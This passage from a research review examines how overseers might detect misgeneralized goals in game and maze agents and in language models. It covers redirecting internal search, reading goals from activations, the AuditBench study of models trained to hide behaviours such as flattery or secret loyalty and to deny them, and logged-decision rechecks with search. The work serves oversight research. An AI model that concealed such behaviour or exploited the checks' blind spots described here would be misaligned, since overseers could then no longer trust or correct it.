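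Readers of his post objected that regular improvement on familiar data does not give precise predictions for unfamiliar data, since nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations a system might meet. They also argued that the earlier objection about using extra computing power to make training data applies to safety, because the larger dataset would eventually include the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would have found. Removing those solutions could be as hard as controlling the search. The second objection is especially relevant to distilled systems, because their training data come from a search.

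A third reader argued that describing a network as a model of its training data does not make it harmless, because almost any system fits that description, including one that searches internally. Millidge accepted that this was possible but thought that a fixed number of layers and a lack of recurrence would make powerful internal search difficult. The evidence from Leela partly supports him, since T82's look-ahead seems to fade at about seven moves. The Sokoban agents, however, have recurrence and compare alternative routes.

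CoinRun does not fit his view well. The agent failed by staying close to its training behaviour and running to the right-hand end of the level. Staying close to training behaviour limits how inventive a system without search can be in pursuing a wrong goal, which may well limit the harm, but it does not help overseers work out what the goal is. It could even reassure them when they should be worried.

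### Finding and redirecting an internal search

If a network does search internally, overseers might be able to find the search with interpretability tools and replace its goal with one that people have chosen, as the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed. This would fix a network that had learned the wrong objective, although people would still have to specify the right one.

The proposal works only if the network has a search routine that accepts different goals. Wentworth expects training to produce one because solving a hard problem involves solving many smaller ones, and a single general routine takes up less of the network than a separate routine for each. The routine would call itself to solve the smaller problems. Overseers would replace only the goal of the outermost call.

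Critics doubt that networks will be organized this way. A network limited to $10^{15}$ operations cannot compare $10^{100}$ plans, so it has to generate a few promising ones and choose among them. Most of the work then goes into generating the plans. If that part of the network still generates plans for the old goal, changing the goal used for the final choice may achieve little.

One example in the discussion was A\* search, a standard pathfinding method that relies on an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. An estimate tuned to one goal may be useless for another. Wentworth replied that general methods can produce estimates for any goal. In a maze, for instance, a program can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to whichever square it needs to reach. One critic accepted that a trained network could work like this, but expected real networks to be closely tuned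 to their training tasks.

Bush and colleagues redirected a Sokoban agent by editing its activations, which is encouraging for Wentworth's proposal. But they edited the planned route itself, whereas Wentworth wants to change the goal and have the network replan. Researchers have found representations of future moves in Leela, but these are not an objective that someone could replace.

### Reading goals inside networks

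In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent was trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always within the 5×5 squares at the top right of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

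The researchers first tried to predict the agent's choice from the maze layout. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Always predicting the cheese was correct 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to that split, was correct 82.4% of the time. The agent therefore pursued different goals in different circumstances, and an overseer looking for a single goal would have been mistaken.

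In one layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the location of the cheese. To find out whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

Raising a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, often drew the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found. The 11 channels also represent the cheese, which was the intended goal, while an overseer would most want to find the circuits behind the unintended goal of reaching the corner.

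*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes on the activations of a language model navigating a grid. The probes could recover a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as several planned moves. The activations contained more about the layout and later moves before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards.

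These results show that some goal-related information is readable, but the prompt had specified the goal, so the researchers knew which square to train a probe to find. An overseer who didn't know a network's goal would not know what to train the probe on. According to the paper, there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an investigator can identify a model's hidden behaviour without being told what it is. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. Another language model then investigated each one with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as successful if any guess was right.

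| Tools available to the investigator | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus edits to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The idea of having a model write the user's next message came from earlier auditing work by Marks and colleagues. The best tools changed only what the investigator gave the target model to read or complete. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On comparable models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%.

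Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the investigator, which sometimes neglected the tool or failed to draw the right conclusion. Khanna and colleagues similarly found that people need a procedure as well as a search tree.

Researchers deliberately planted the behaviours in the *AuditBench* models, and some, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation, so the success rates may not apply to goals that a network learns by accident. The rates still suggest that investigators can uncover hidden behaviour fairly often but not reliably, and that prompting a model currently works better than examining its activations. Overseers of a chess or maze network cannot hold a conversation with it, so they cannot use the most successful tools.

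### Rerunning logged decisions with search

An operator who drops the search to save time can still use it for checking, since a check does not have to finish within the milliseconds available for a decision. It has five steps:

1. The system logs every state it meets and the action the network chose.
2. Overseers draw a random sample of these decisions, preferably from separate runs, because decisions within a run are not independent.
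3. They run a long search from each logged state.
4. Where the search chooses a different action, they estimate the amortization gap from the search's own ratings.
5. They study the largest gaps and look for patterns.

With 800 simulations per decision, checking 3,000 decisions takes 2.4 million network evaluations, while searching before each of a million decisions would take 800 million. The check requires a simulator or a good model, so operators who dropped the search because they had neither cannot use it.

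Most disagreements between the network and the search will have nothing to do with goals. In the Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues, the network failed to predict the search's move about 47% of the time. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 decisions would contain about 1,400 disagreements, many between moves of nearly equal value. Ranking the disagreements by the difference in value between the two moves helps. A wrong goal should also produce a pattern, such as repeated detours toward keys, whereas ordinary mistakes should occur in many kinds of state.

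Suppose overseers study the sample and find no decision that served a wrong goal. If such decisions occurred at a rate $r$, the probability of finding none in $n$ independent samples would be $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 samples, $r$ is about 0.1%, so the overseers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that. A system that makes a million decisions a day could still make up to 1,000 bad ones. Reducing the bound to one in a million would take about three million samples. The bound covers only the conditions in which the system made the logged decisions, so overseers need a new sample after the environment changes.

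This calculation assumes that the check detects every decision that serves a wrong goal. If it detects only a fraction $d$ of these decisions, the bound becomes roughly $3/(nd)$. With 3,000 samples, the bound is 0.2% if the check detects half of them and 1% if it detects a tenth. If the check detects none, a clean sample provides no bound.

Dropping search can hide wrong goals when the search uses the same faulty values as the network. Suppose action A leads to an outcome worth 0.2 and action B to one worth 0.6, but the network values A's outcome at 0.9 because it contains keys, and so chooses A.

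| Search used for the rerun | Score of A | Score of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops early, with the network's own leaf values | 0.9 | 0.6 | Agrees with the network |
| Reaches the end, with a reward model that has the same fault | 0.9 | 0.6 | Agrees with the network |
| Reaches the end, with the true reward | 0.2 | 0.6 | Disagrees |
| Stops early, with leaf values from a network without the fault | 0.2 | 0.6 | Disagrees |

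As with the keys and chests, a longer search helps only if it reaches real rewards. Overseers can therefore learn more from decisions whose consequences arrive soon, such as those near the end of a run. They could also use leaf values from a second network, but one trained on similar data may have the same fault, as Grupen and colleagues' separately trained Connect Four networks often did.

Rerunning search with the network's own values is still worthwhile because it can catch faults that lie only in the policy output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes puzzles where Leela's late layers overrode the right move. In nearly all of them, its value output still favoured that move, so even a one-step search would have flagged the decision. The rerun may also indirectly reveal a shared wrong goal, because a deeper search toward that goal could choose something conspicuous, such as a long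 detour for keys that the network had overlooked. Overseers should therefore examine what the search chose in each disagreement and not assume its choice was better.

### Comparing detection with and without search

No published experiment appears to have measured how often overseers detect a wrong goal with and without explicit search. The closest is a study by Dodge and colleagues, who showed 22 people the same Tug of War agent making the same decisions. Some could explore its search tree, while others saw only the candidate actions and a value for each.

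| Statements based on the explanation | With the tree | Values only |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 23 | 7 |
| Inferences about the agent | 16 | 9 |
| Bug reports | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 20 |

All four bug reports from people without the tree questioned the agent's strategy, such as why it had bought nothing in a certain round. People with the tree also identified specific false predictions, such as a wrong number of enemy troops. They reported less mental effort but more frustration than those without it.

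The study supports the claim that a search tree gives overseers something to check. It is weaker evidence that a tree helps them detect wrong goals, because the faults concerned predictions and strategy. The numbers are small, and the count of bug reports includes statements that the explanation was confusing. The agent used its search in both conditions, so the experiment measured the effect of hiding the tree, not of switching off the search.

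A direct test could adapt this design to the keys and chests:

1. Researchers train many agents with different proportions of keys and chests, so that some learn to hoard keys and others learn to open chests. They establish which is which on levels that the overseers never see.
2. They record each agent on levels like those in training, where both kinds behave alike.
3. Overseers see the same actions with one of four kinds of evidence: nothing more, the value of each action, a search tree with the network's own leaf values, or a tree that extends to real rewards.
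4. The overseers predict which agents will hoard keys when keys become plentiful. The agents with the right goal reveal how often overseers raise false alarms.
5. The researchers repeat the test with the search actually switched off, which changes the agents' behaviour as well as the evidence.

All groups should follow the same review procedure, since Khanna and colleagues found that the procedure has a large effect. If a tree raised the detection rate from 40% to 60%, the experiment would need about 95 independent judgments per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Language models could act as additional overseers, as in *AuditBench*, where each combination of model and tool had 16 investigations. Comparing the two kinds of tree would show how much of any advantage depends on the search reaching real rewards.
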